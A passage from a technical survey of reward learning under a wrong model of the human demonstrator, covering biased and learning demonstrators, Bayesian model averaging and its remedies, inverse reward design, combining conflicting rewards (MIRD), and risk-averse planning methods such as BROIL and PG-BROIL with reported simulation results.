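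The researchers tested six demonstrators in simulated mazes, each with and without Boltzmann noise. One was optimal. Two were hyperbolic discounters, a naive one that gave in to nearby temptations and one that took detours to avoid them. Of the other three, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident about this. The table shows the percentage of the possible reward that a machine would get by planning with the inferred reward. The last column gives the results when an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour replaces the network.

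| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, no rewards known | Exact planner, assume optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive discounter | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
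| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner did better on average than either assumption, but this depends on which demonstrators the average includes. For the six without noise, assuming optimality and learning from known rewards both averaged 86.6%. With the overconfident demonstrator, assuming optimality did better by more than five points. Shah and colleagues suggest that their test was easy, because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square shows which square that is, and a machine can then get nearly all the reward by going there and staying.

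Switching from the network to an exact planner mattered more than learning the bias. For every demonstrator without noise, the exact planner did better than both learning methods, even though it assumed the wrong bias for five of the six. But when it learned from two of the noisy demonstrators, it got less than 9% of the reward. In these mazes, ignoring noise reduced the reward far more than ignoring a systematic bias did, which supports the advice not to overestimate β.

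Shah and colleagues also tried the second method without first training the network on an optimal planner, and this version predicted behaviour well but inferred the reward badly. With the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly in mazes with new walls, more than any other method, but planning with its inferred reward obtained only 2.6% of the maximum true reward. The exact planner predicted only 26% of actions but obtained 98% of the reward. Its accuracy was low partly because several actions are often equally good, which makes the demonstrator's exact choice hard to predict. But the failure without initial training is also what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

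The first method had 7,000 example policies with known rewards. Nobody could collect that many from one person.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

All the methods so far assume that the demonstrator's way of acting stays the same, but people improve with practice. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who began with no knowledge of a slippery grid and updated their estimates of each action's value after every attempt. The reward learner considered 25 possible rewards, each with a prior probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, a reward learner that treated the demonstrator as fully trained assigned the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Treating a trained demonstrator as a beginner was about as bad.

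The early attempts misled the learner most, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them. As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, a roughly correct model was usually enough. The simulated beginners had a parameter between 0 and 1 that set how much they relied on the actual outcome of an attempt rather than on their running estimates. When the true value was 0.5, the learner gave the correct reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value from 0 to 0.8.

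A beginner can even reveal preferences that an expert would not. Suppose two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows the choice of button makes no difference, so their presses reveal nothing. A beginner who gets an apple from the first button and presses it again probably likes apples. The learner can use this only if it sees what the beginner got and knows how beginners update their estimates.

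*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from people who are still learning, under two assumptions. One is that the person has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero. An observer can then find the best option but may learn nothing about the others. For example, if someone watches only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether they dislike all other films or like every genre equally. A system that always recommends the genre they chose last will do almost as well as they do, but it will have no basis for choosing another genre when there are no thrillers left.

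The other assumption is that the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the true rewards fast enough. The observer can then recover the differences between rewards from how often the person chooses each option:

estimated r(a) − estimated r(b) = (1/β) · log(frequency of a / frequency of b)

If β is 1 and someone watches thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30%, thrillers are worth about 0.69 (log 2) more to them. The person's early experimentation distorts these frequencies, but its influence fades as they make more choices. The observer needs to know β, and the guaranteed accuracy gets worse if the person rarely chooses some options.

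### Wrong assumptions about the available options

A learner with the right model of planning can still be wrong about which options the person considered. To find out which of these errors matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who picked the best path they knew of across a grid with lava. The learner always included the chosen path among the options it assumed, so it could not detect its error from the choice. The table shows average regret compared with a learner that knew the person's actual options, so a negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

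| Did the person have the best option? | Options the learner assumed | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.23 |
| No | Some missing, some added | 2.06 |

If the person had the best option, the errors were mostly harmless. The first two rows are exact opposites because the person picks the same path from either set of options, so swapping the person's set with the learner's turns any loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both orders are equally likely.

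The worst errors came when the person lacked the best option and the learner also left out some of the options the person had. Suppose someone has only two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the learner omits the other path and adds several shorter ones with less lava, the chosen path is the longest and has the most lava. The learner then infers that the person wants a long walk through lava, the opposite of what they want. Regret reached 24.7 in one case, but median regret was zero for every kind of error, so the wrong assumption usually didn't change what the robot did.

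Freedman and colleagues advise designers to assume too many options rather than too few, because the learner is then less likely to omit the options that the person rejected. The evidence for this is limited, since there were only 24 cases of each kind and the averages of 0.04 and −0.04 are tiny next to a standard deviation of 0.49. Assuming too many options can also reverse a preference, as in the supermarket example, where the learner wrongly added the cheaper peanuts. With a larger set, the person also chooses something the learner had ruled out less often, so the learner gets fewer warnings that the set is wrong.

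Another test used a more realistic bias. The simulated person took the word "goal" to mean that every path had to end there, and so did not consider a better path that avoided the lava without reaching the goal. The learner assumed that the person had considered and rejected that path. Regret was 0.67, even though the learner had erred in the recommended direction.

### From planted biases to people

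Of these studies, only the one by Ghosal and colleagues included real people. Seven participants each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. To test each reward, the researchers fitted β to the data from the other four. They made the demonstrations difficult by adding slippery controls, and for these the fitted β led to lower regret than the default of 1. It made little difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

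The researchers told the participants which reward to pursue, so they could measure regret as they would in a simulation. This works only if people adopt the assigned reward. If someone misunderstood the points for one colour, the method would count the misunderstanding as noise. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of calibration may be difficult in other settings.

Calibration could also make a learner overconfident. The assigned rewards contained only features that the learner already had, so the fitted β measured how carefully people pursue a goal that the learner can represent. At home, the same people may care about something that the learner has no feature for. The learner would then apply a high β from the calibration tasks to behaviour that it can't explain. The simulations would not reveal this problem, because the learner could at least approximately represent the true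 reward in all of them.

Simulations give stronger evidence that a method can fail than that it works. One short-sighted demonstrator is enough to show that the Boltzmann model is not a safe default, although it doesn't show how often real people would cause the same error. A success applies only to the biases that the researchers chose. If Ghosal and colleagues had simulated only optimistic demonstrators, they would have concluded that fitting β to biased behaviour is useless. The studies also overlap, since Dragan co-wrote four of them and Ghosal and colleagues took their bias formulas from Chan and colleagues.

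*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, rather than a particular bias or noise model. It looks for the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards compatible with that limit. Someone still has to set the limit, and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

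## Simulated demonstrators: averaging over human models and combining conflicting evidence

A learner that doesn't know how a person makes decisions can keep several human models and let each contribute to its conclusion. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's conclusion by that model's posterior probability:

P(θ | D) = Σ P(θ | D, m) · P(m | D), where the sum runs over the human models m

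Here D is the observed behaviour and θ is the reward. The weight P(m | D) is proportional to the prior probability of model m times the probability of D under m, averaged over the learner's prior on θ.

Suppose Alice has lunch at either a vegetarian café or a donut shop. After observing her for a few days, a learner with a Boltzmann model infers a 20% chance that she prefers the café, while a learner whose human model allows for temptation infers an 80% chance. If the two models are equally probable, the average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50%, and a robot with that posterior has good reason to ask her which she prefers.

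The weights can depend on choices that seem harmless, such as the width of a prior. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) describes a parameter whose estimate will probably fall between −1 and 1. If the designer widens the prior's scale from 10 to 100, the estimate hardly moves, but the model's posterior probability falls by a factor of about 10. A human model can therefore lose most of its weight because its designer chose a wide prior over the size of the rewards.

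### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that jointly infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases from a few actions they take when choosing a restaurant. Each hypothesis specifies how much the person likes each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how noisy their choices are, and whether and how steeply they discount the future. Summing the posterior over the beliefs and biases gives an estimate of the preferences averaged over the possible models of the person.

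The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. If k is 1 per day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the later sum is worth $55 to them now. Thirty days ahead, the same two options are worth about $3.23 and $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes their mind when the day comes. A naive person doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated one does.

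In one scenario, a person sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and goes into the donut shop. Someone who simply wanted donuts would have gone to a nearer branch, and someone who simply wanted the café would have walked past the shop. If the person knows the area, the remaining explanations are very noisy choices or naive discounting. Under naive discounting, the person must value the café more than the donuts, since they headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts when they passed the shop.

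In another scenario, a person reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. They may have foreseen the temptation, or they may have been heading to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The learner's posterior therefore links what the person believed about the noodle shop to whether they like noodles. They probably like noodles if they thought the shop was open, but the learner can infer nothing about this from the walk if they knew it was closed.

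Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one of these walks in their own words. For both walks, people's three leading explanations matched the model's. Another 120 people had already seen the walker favour the café and knew that the walker had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

In the last test, the same walker chose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, whereas a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the café. The similarity between these percentages supports the model less than it seems to, because 27 out of 50 is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, and the share of people who chose an answer differs from one learner's degree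 of belief. The walker was also invented, so the judges' agreement shows that the model's inferences seem natural to people, not that they are correct.

*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) had people predict the choices of artificial agents with preset preferences. A continuous Bayesian model matched people's predictions better than non-Bayesian models or models that sorted the agents into a few types.

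### When the average becomes a single model

Averaging hedges only while several models keep a substantial weight. Suppose Alice eats donuts two days in three. The Boltzmann model predicts donuts on 80% of days and the temptation model on 40%, so both are wrong. The average advantage of the Boltzmann model per lunch is

(2/3) · log(0.8/0.4) + (1/3) · log(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.1

The unit is the nat, used for natural logarithms of probabilities. These advantages add up, so the odds between the models grow roughly as exp(0.1n), where n is the number of lunches. The odds are e⁵, or about 148 to 1, after fifty lunches and about 22,000 to 1 after a hundred.

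If each model's own conclusion stays the same, the averaged probability that Alice prefers the café falls from 50% to 20.4% after 50 lunches, practically the same as the Boltzmann learner's. The averaging learner now assigns high probability to a human model that predicts her lunches badly, because the alternative predicts them slightly worse.

Yao and colleagues state that, in general, if the true model is not on the list, Bayesian model averaging eventually selects the single model closest to the truth in KL divergence. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, a neuroscience study, reports the same behavior. When the researchers removed the correct model from their list, the posterior concentrated on one or two of the remaining models instead of spreading evenly over them.

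If two wrong models fit about equally well, the weights can still become extreme, but chance determines which model they favor. Suppose neither model fits better on average, and the log-ratio of the probabilities they assign to each observation has a standard deviation of 0.5. After 400 observations, the total will typically be about 10 away from zero, which means odds of 22,000 to 1 for one model or the other. A second set of observations could easily favor the other model. Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, reduce this instability by resampling the data many times and averaging the model probabilities across the resamples. When one of the models is correct, their method favors it slightly less strongly than ordinary model averaging does.

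### Remedies from statistics

The learner can slow the collapse by tempering the likelihood, which means raising it to a power below 1. *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (Miller and Dunson, 2015) uses the power 1/(1 + n/α), where n is the number of observations and the designer chooses α. The learner then updates as if it had 1/(1/n + 1/α) observations, which never exceeds α. With α = 20, Alice's 50 lunches count as about 14, and the odds are about 4 to 1 instead of 148 to 1. However many lunches the learner sees, the odds stay below about 7.4 to 1, and the probability that she prefers the café stays above 27%.

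Miller and Dunson derive this from the assumption that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of data that the model would fit. They illustrate it with a coin that should be fair but lands heads 51% of the time because of small errors in the experiment. With enough tosses, ordinary Bayesian inference rejects the fair coin. A tempered version that tolerates errors of about two percentage points keeps favouring the fair coin at 51% heads but rejects it at 56%.

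The disadvantage is that a learner whose model is better than expected stays needlessly uncertain. Someone also has to choose the power. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) recommends an external criterion, such as prediction errors on test data. But *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie and Fong, 2024) proves that the power has no meaningful effect on predictions in moderate to large samples, so prediction errors may not help to choose it.

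Stacking abandons posterior weights altogether. Yao and colleagues choose the weights w that make the combined prediction as accurate as possible:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ · p(yᵢ | all other observations, model k)

The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Each model predicts each observation after being fitted only to the other observations, which discourages overfitting. In Alice's case, stacking gives about two-thirds of the weight to the Boltzmann model and one-third to the temptation model, because (2/3) × 80% + (1/3) × 40% is 67%, the true frequency of donuts. More data make these weights more precise instead of pushing one of them to zero.

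McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, extend this idea to all the parameters of a model. An ordinary posterior gives more weight to parameters that predict well individually, while theirs weights parameters so that their combined prediction is good. Their posterior concentrates on one value if the model is correct and otherwise stays spread out however much data arrives, so the remaining spread could also be a sign of misfit.

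However, these weights are hard to interpret as beliefs about what someone wants. Applying Alice's stacking weights to the two conclusions about the café gives 40%, but the weights only describe which blend of models best predicts her lunches, not how likely each model is to be right about her preferences.

Tests of whether tempering guards against a wrong human model are hard to find. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) tempers the likelihood for a different purpose, to make it easier to search for the single best-scoring reward.

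### Treating a written reward as evidence

Evidence about what someone wants can also come from a reward function they wrote. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat such a function as a clue to the designer's true reward, on the grounds that designers usually check only whether it produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Their human model is therefore a model of how people write rewards:

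P(written θ̃ | true θ) ∝ exp(β · E[θ · φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the behaviour of a robot that optimises θ̃ in the training environment, and the expectation is the true reward of that behaviour. A designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good results in that environment.

Exact inference requires comparing θ̃ with every other reward the designer could have written, and each one requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. The first is to sample some of the alternatives. In the second, the robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under θ̃, treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL.

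They tested this in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Apart from the target, the training map contains only dirt and grass. The test map is 5% lava, which the designer forgot to mention. Every possible weight on lava produces the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence about that weight, and it stays uncertain in the posterior.

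A robot that maximised the posterior's average reward would ignore this uncertainty, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst of a sample of rewards. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 numerical sensor readings per square. All methods did much worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The robot that treated the reward as evidence faced a harder inference, because it had to find a reward on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

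The method depends on knowing which situations the designer considered. If the training map had contained lava and the designer had overlooked the robot's route through it, the robot would have treated the zero weight on lava as deliberate. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid good things the designer forgot, such as a pot of gold.

### When two rewards conflict

A learner may get conflicting evidence about the reward from two sources. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have said it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. At least one of the learner's human models is wrong, but it is unclear which.

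The standard way to combine two sources of feedback is to multiply their likelihoods. When the sources conflict, every candidate reward has a low likelihood under at least one of them, and normalizing the product hides this. It is still common to combine different kinds of feedback under one human model. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops all as Boltzmann choices.

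Suppose two sources each estimate the value of cake, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. If the estimates are 3 and 0 and the prior is flat, multiplying the two likelihoods gives a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.71. If the estimates are 30 and 0, the mean moves to 15, but the standard deviation is still 0.71. However much the sources disagree, the learner becomes more certain than either of them and may settle on a value that neither supports.

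Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the learner to retreat to a broader distribution instead. They set out four properties that this distribution should have:

- It should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. This protects the learner if errors affected some weights in each source independently.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs between features.
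- It should be informative about good behaviour. If both sources lead a household robot to wash dishes with soap, the robot shouldn't have to ask about soap.
- It should give similar probability to the behaviours that the two sources recommend, even if one source uses much larger numbers.

The second property matters in the example of an assistant that books a flight for Alice. She says she wants the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. Her statement gives weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her past purchases give −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The table adds two intermediate weightings.

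| Weight per dollar | Weight per hour | Best flight |
|---|---|---|
| −9 | −1 | $1, 9 hours |
| −1 | −1 | $2, 5 hours |
| −1 | −2 | $6, 2 hours |
| −1 | −9 | $9, 1 hour |

Any of the four flights could be the right one, so the assistant should keep all these weightings as candidates and ask Alice. If it considered only the two original rewards, it would ask her to choose between the two extreme flights.

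### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

The method that Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviours that the two rewards produce, not the rewards themselves. To draw one reward from the new distribution, the learner

1. picks a random number b between 0 and 1,
2. simulates a set of trajectories, each of which optimises the first reward with probability b and the second otherwise, and
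3. runs IRL on the whole set, as if one person with one reward had produced it.

Repeating this with new values of b gives the distribution. The IRL step finds a reward whose optimal behaviour, apart from Boltzmann-like noise, has the same average features as the simulated set. These averages always lie between those of the two original behaviours. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, so the resulting behaviour earns at least as much true reward as the worse of the two originals. This guarantee holds only in the environment where the learner ran the simulations.

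The same property limits what MIRD can find. If Alice cares equally about a dollar and an hour, her penalty is 10 units for each extreme flight and 7 for the $2 flight. Nearly all of MIRD's simulated trips are on the extreme flights, so it can't identify the $2 flight as the better compromise.

The inferred reward can also be absurd. If the trips are split evenly between the two extreme flights, the IRL step needs a reward that makes these two equally attractive and better than the others, which requires equal weights on dollars and hours. The weights must be positive, because the $2 flight would score best if they were negative. MIRD would therefore infer that Alice likes spending money and sitting on planes. That fits these four flights, but it would lead the assistant to choose long, expensive flights from a new list.

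A variant, MIRD-IF, also simulates trajectories for every reward that mixes the sources' weights feature by feature. For the flights, this adds a reward with weights −1 and −1, which leads to the $2 flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues show that MIRD-IF has the first two properties, which MIRD lacks, but is informative only in a weak sense, because it guarantees agreement on behaviour only if all the mixed rewards lead to the same behaviour. The number of mixed rewards doubles with each feature on which the sources differ, so 20 such features give about a million.

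### Keeping the flour or making the dough

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared MIRD, MIRD-IF and five simpler methods in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, and no step is reversible. Its planner penalises actions that reduce the reward the robot could still obtain later, averaged over the reward functions in the distribution.

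In one test, the first source valued cake at 3 and toast at 0, the second valued toast at 3 and cake at 0, and both valued pasta at 1. In another, both sources favoured cake, one with a value of 1 and the other with about 0.1.

| Way of combining the rewards | Sources disagree on cake and toast | Both favour cake |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | Makes cake or toast | Makes cake |
| Multiply bell-curve likelihoods | Keeps the flour | Does not make cake |
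| Average them with random weights | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| Pick a random feature-by-feature mix | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| Average the mixes with random weights | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |
| MIRD | Makes dough | Makes cake |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps the flour | Makes cake |

Multiplying the likelihoods failed when the sources agreed because the resulting bell curve, centred on 0.55, left a 22% chance that Alice disliked cake. The planner therefore protected its ability to avoid making cake.

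In another test, toast had a value of 1 in one source and cake had a value between 0.01 and 0.7 in the other. The robot should have made dough and stopped, since either dish might have been right. With MIRD and MIRD-IF, the robot was the least likely to favor toast just because its value was larger. Sometimes, however, it did nothing, because the IRL step had given dough a negative value.

When the sources disagree, whether the robot should make dough depends on why they disagree. If errors affected the weights independently, both high values could be wrong and Alice might want pasta, so the robot should keep the flour. If each source describes a dish she sometimes wants, pasta is irrelevant and making dough is useful progress. The robot receives the same two inputs in both cases, so no single way of combining them can be right in both.

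Wrongly making dough is the worse mistake, though, because it rules out pasta for good, while wrongly keeping the flour only delays lunch. The broader distribution is therefore safer if Alice is there to answer a question, but it may be too broad to permit any useful action if the robot must act alone. Krasheninnikov and colleagues likewise recommend MIRD for acting and MIRD-IF for greater robustness. They did not test how well either works when the robot can ask questions.

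Neither method protects against a mistake that the sources share. If both sources overrate cake, MIRD treats what they agree on as correct, so the robot bakes a cake.

### Tests on real choices

Few studies have tested these methods directly with real demonstrators. Evans and colleagues used people only as judges, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated the designer and left human studies to future work, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues wrote most of their conflicting rewards by hand.

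In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) come closer with an experiment on mixing two human models. They used recorded demonstrations from 60 people who moved through grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible rewards. Some participants only earned points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive a bonus for the learner's points.

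A literal human model assumes Boltzmann choices, and a pedagogic one assumes that the person also tries to reveal the reward. Suppose someone avoids a safe-looking shortcut across the grass. Under the literal model, they may have had no preference between grass and pavement. A pedagogic demonstrator would have crossed the grass to show that this was allowed, if it were, so staying off it is strong evidence against crossing.

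Even from people who were trying to teach, the robot with the literal model inferred the reward at least as accurately as the robot with the pedagogic model, although the difference was not significant. Only 70% of the people in the teaching group fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. An even mixture of the two models, applied to each action, predicted this group's behaviour far better than either model alone. But a robot that used the mixture inferred the reward no more accurately, and it made no difference to estimate how pedagogic each person was. Methods that choose weights by predictive accuracy may therefore not improve reward inference.

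Milli and Dragan also construct an example in which the human model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring the reward. Three people with goal A take routes 1, 1 and 2, while six people with goal B take route 2 twice and route 3 four times. One model gives route 2 a probability of 1/3 under either goal, exactly matching these frequencies. Another wrongly raises this to 2/3 under goal B. The nine walks are four times as likely under the accurate model, so model averaging would give it four times the weight. Yet when someone takes route 2, the accurate model gives even odds on the two goals, while the inaccurate one correctly gives odds of 2 to 1 for B.

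The example works because the learner starts with equal odds for A and B, although B is twice as common in the data. The error in the second model happens to offset the error in the prior. With the right prior, the accurate model would also give odds of 2 to 1 for B.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply joint inference to language models rather than to people or programs with a planted bias. They had the models play three games in which private gain conflicts with the interests of others or the environment. From the choices, they jointly estimated each model's preferences, how far ahead it planned, how strongly it discounted the future, and how often it repeated itself or chose at random.

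Estimating preferences and flaws together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning, and estimates from one game had some predictive value in the others. Predicting choices in another game is a harder test than fitting the same one, but it doesn't directly test whether the estimated preferences are correct. Abels and colleagues also compared the estimates with 24 sets of priorities they had instructed the models to follow. The broad priorities matched, but the exact weights varied between models and games. A mismatch could mean either that the inference was wrong or that the language model didn't adopt the priorities it was given.

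## Simulated demonstrators: policies that guard against the worst plausible reward

A learner that still considers several rewards possible has to choose one course of action. Suppose a delivery robot gives equal probability to ten rewards and comes to a strip of unfamiliar flooring. If it goes round, it earns 5 under every reward. If it drives across, it earns 10 under nine of the rewards and −20 under the tenth, in which the floor is fragile. Driving across earns (9 × 10 − 20)/10 = 7 on average, so a robot that maximises average reward drives across. A robot that guards against the worst of the ten rewards goes round, because its worst result is then 5 rather than −20.

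Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise had their robot in Lavaland plan for the worst reward in a sample. Other methods let the designer choose how much weight to give the worst cases, or don't use probabilities.

### Max-min planning

Max-min IRL looks for the policy whose lowest return, over a set of candidate rewards, is as high as possible. A common variant first subtracts the demonstrator's return from the policy's. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes this variant as a game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the reward under which that policy's return falls furthest below the demonstrator's. If the policy at least matches the demonstrator's return under that reward, it does so under every reward in the set, so the learner doesn't need to find out which one is right.

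This argument holds only if the true reward is in the set, as *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) states. The classic algorithms restrict the set to weighted sums of features the designer chose.

*Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) gives an algorithm that finds an approximate max-min policy by solving many ordinary planning problems. In each round, the algorithm picks unfavourable reward weights and plans for them. It then mixes the policies from all the rounds. With more rounds, the mixture's guaranteed return approaches the best possible guarantee.

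### Weighing the average against the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise known as BROIL. It maximises

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (CVaR of the return)

Both terms use the learner's posterior over rewards. CVaR is the average return over the worst fraction q of that posterior. The parameter λ ranges from 0, where the learner considers only the worst cases, to 1, where it plans for the average reward.

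For the delivery robot with q = 0.1, the CVaR of driving across is −20, because the worst tenth of the posterior is the single bad reward. Driving across therefore scores 7λ − 20(1 − λ) = 27λ − 20, and going round scores 5, so driving across scores higher only if λ exceeds 25/27, or about 0.93. If q is 0.2, the worst fifth contains one return of −20 and one of 10, so the CVaR rises to −5 and the threshold for λ falls to about 0.83.

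BROIL turns this into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Its main variables are u(s, a), the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The policy's return under reward i is then a simple weighted sum,

vᵢ = Σ u(s, a) · rᵢ(s, a)

The constraints require every u to be at least zero and the visits to be consistent with the dynamics. The visits to each state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other states. The CVaR fits into the program because it equals

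max over σ of σ − (1/q) · Σ pᵢ · max(0, σ − vᵢ)

where pᵢ is the posterior probability of reward i. When the robot drives across, σ = 10 gives 10 − 10 × 0.1 × 30 = −20, and no other σ gives a higher value. Once the program has found u, it divides each u(s, a) by the total for state s to get the probability of each action. Problems with thousands of states take a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

Brown and colleagues first tested BROIL without a demonstrator, on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Replacing parts is expensive, but not replacing them has a small chance of costing far more. At λ = 1 the policy never replaces anything, while at λ = 0 it sometimes replaces parts in middle-aged machines and always does in the oldest ones. Policies between these extremes did much better in the worst 1% of cases with only a small loss in expected return.

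In the second test, a single demonstration crossed a grid to an exit using only white cells. It suggested that red cells were worse but not by how much, and it didn't include a corner from which the shortest route to the exit crosses red. The test compared BROIL with maximum-entropy IRL, which ignores risk, and with LPAL, a max-min method. LPAL always avoided red but also tried to reproduce the demonstrator's exact mixture of features, so it moved erratically and didn't always finish quickly. Maximum-entropy IRL also moved erratically and sometimes crossed red.

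At λ = 0, BROIL's path depended on whether it measured the return itself or the return minus the demonstrator's return. With the return itself, it took a shortcut through one red cell, because some plausible rewards penalized white cells heavily too, and a long detour would then lose a lot of reward. With the demonstrator's return subtracted, the worst cases were rewards that made red much worse than white, so it avoided red completely.

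BROIL beat both alternatives on expected return and on CVaR. However, Brown and colleagues computed both scores from the learner's own posterior, and BROIL maximises these same quantities. The test had no true reward to compare with, so it couldn't show whether BROIL protects against an error in the posterior.

### A version for larger problems

The linear program needs a list of all the states and a model of the dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, scores the same runs under every candidate reward, and adjusts the policy a little in the direction that improves a weighted combination of the scores. The weight on reward i is

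pᵢ · (λ + (1 − λ)/q) if reward i is among the policy's worst fraction q, and pᵢ · λ otherwise

If the delivery robot currently drives across, and λ = 0.5 and q = 0.1 as before, the bad reward gets a weight of 0.1 × 5.5 = 0.55 and the other nine get 0.05 each. As the policy changes, a different reward can become the worst, which makes the weights jump. Javed and colleagues suspect that these jumps explain why training was sometimes unstable near λ = 0. In one navigation task, the policy trained at λ = 0 was worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 on both expected return and CVaR.

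They also tested the method on simulated tasks with a known goal. In TrashBot, a robot has to collect litter without entering a grey border. It learned from three comparisons between pairs of runs that one of the researchers had steered. In Reacher, a robot arm has to touch a target, sometimes with an area of unknown value in the way. The methods tested for comparison included GAIL, a neural-network method that Brown and colleagues count among the max-min approaches. The table shows averages per run.

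| Method | TrashBot: litter collected | TrashBot: steps in border | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in unknown area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the demonstrated actions | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Plan for the likeliest reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 16.8 | 28.4 |
| Plan for the average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 94.5 | 13.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 102.0 | 1.7 |

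The comparison with the average reward is the most informative because that method used the same posterior. In TrashBot, the preferred runs had spent more time in the white area, so the average reward gave being there about as much weight as collecting litter. Many individual rewards in the posterior gave the white area a negative weight. Hedging made the robot more productive as well as safer here, because a robot that also had to do well under those rewards could not just stay in the white area and collected litter instead.

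The differences in Reacher are less certain, because results varied widely between runs and the researchers trained each method only three times. In a boxing video game, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 on average and the best alternative scored 1.7. The reported values of λ were 0.8 for TrashBot, 0.15 for Reacher and 0.3 for boxing. For TrashBot and boxing, the researchers chose the value that had worked best, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do.

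### Sets of rewards without probabilities

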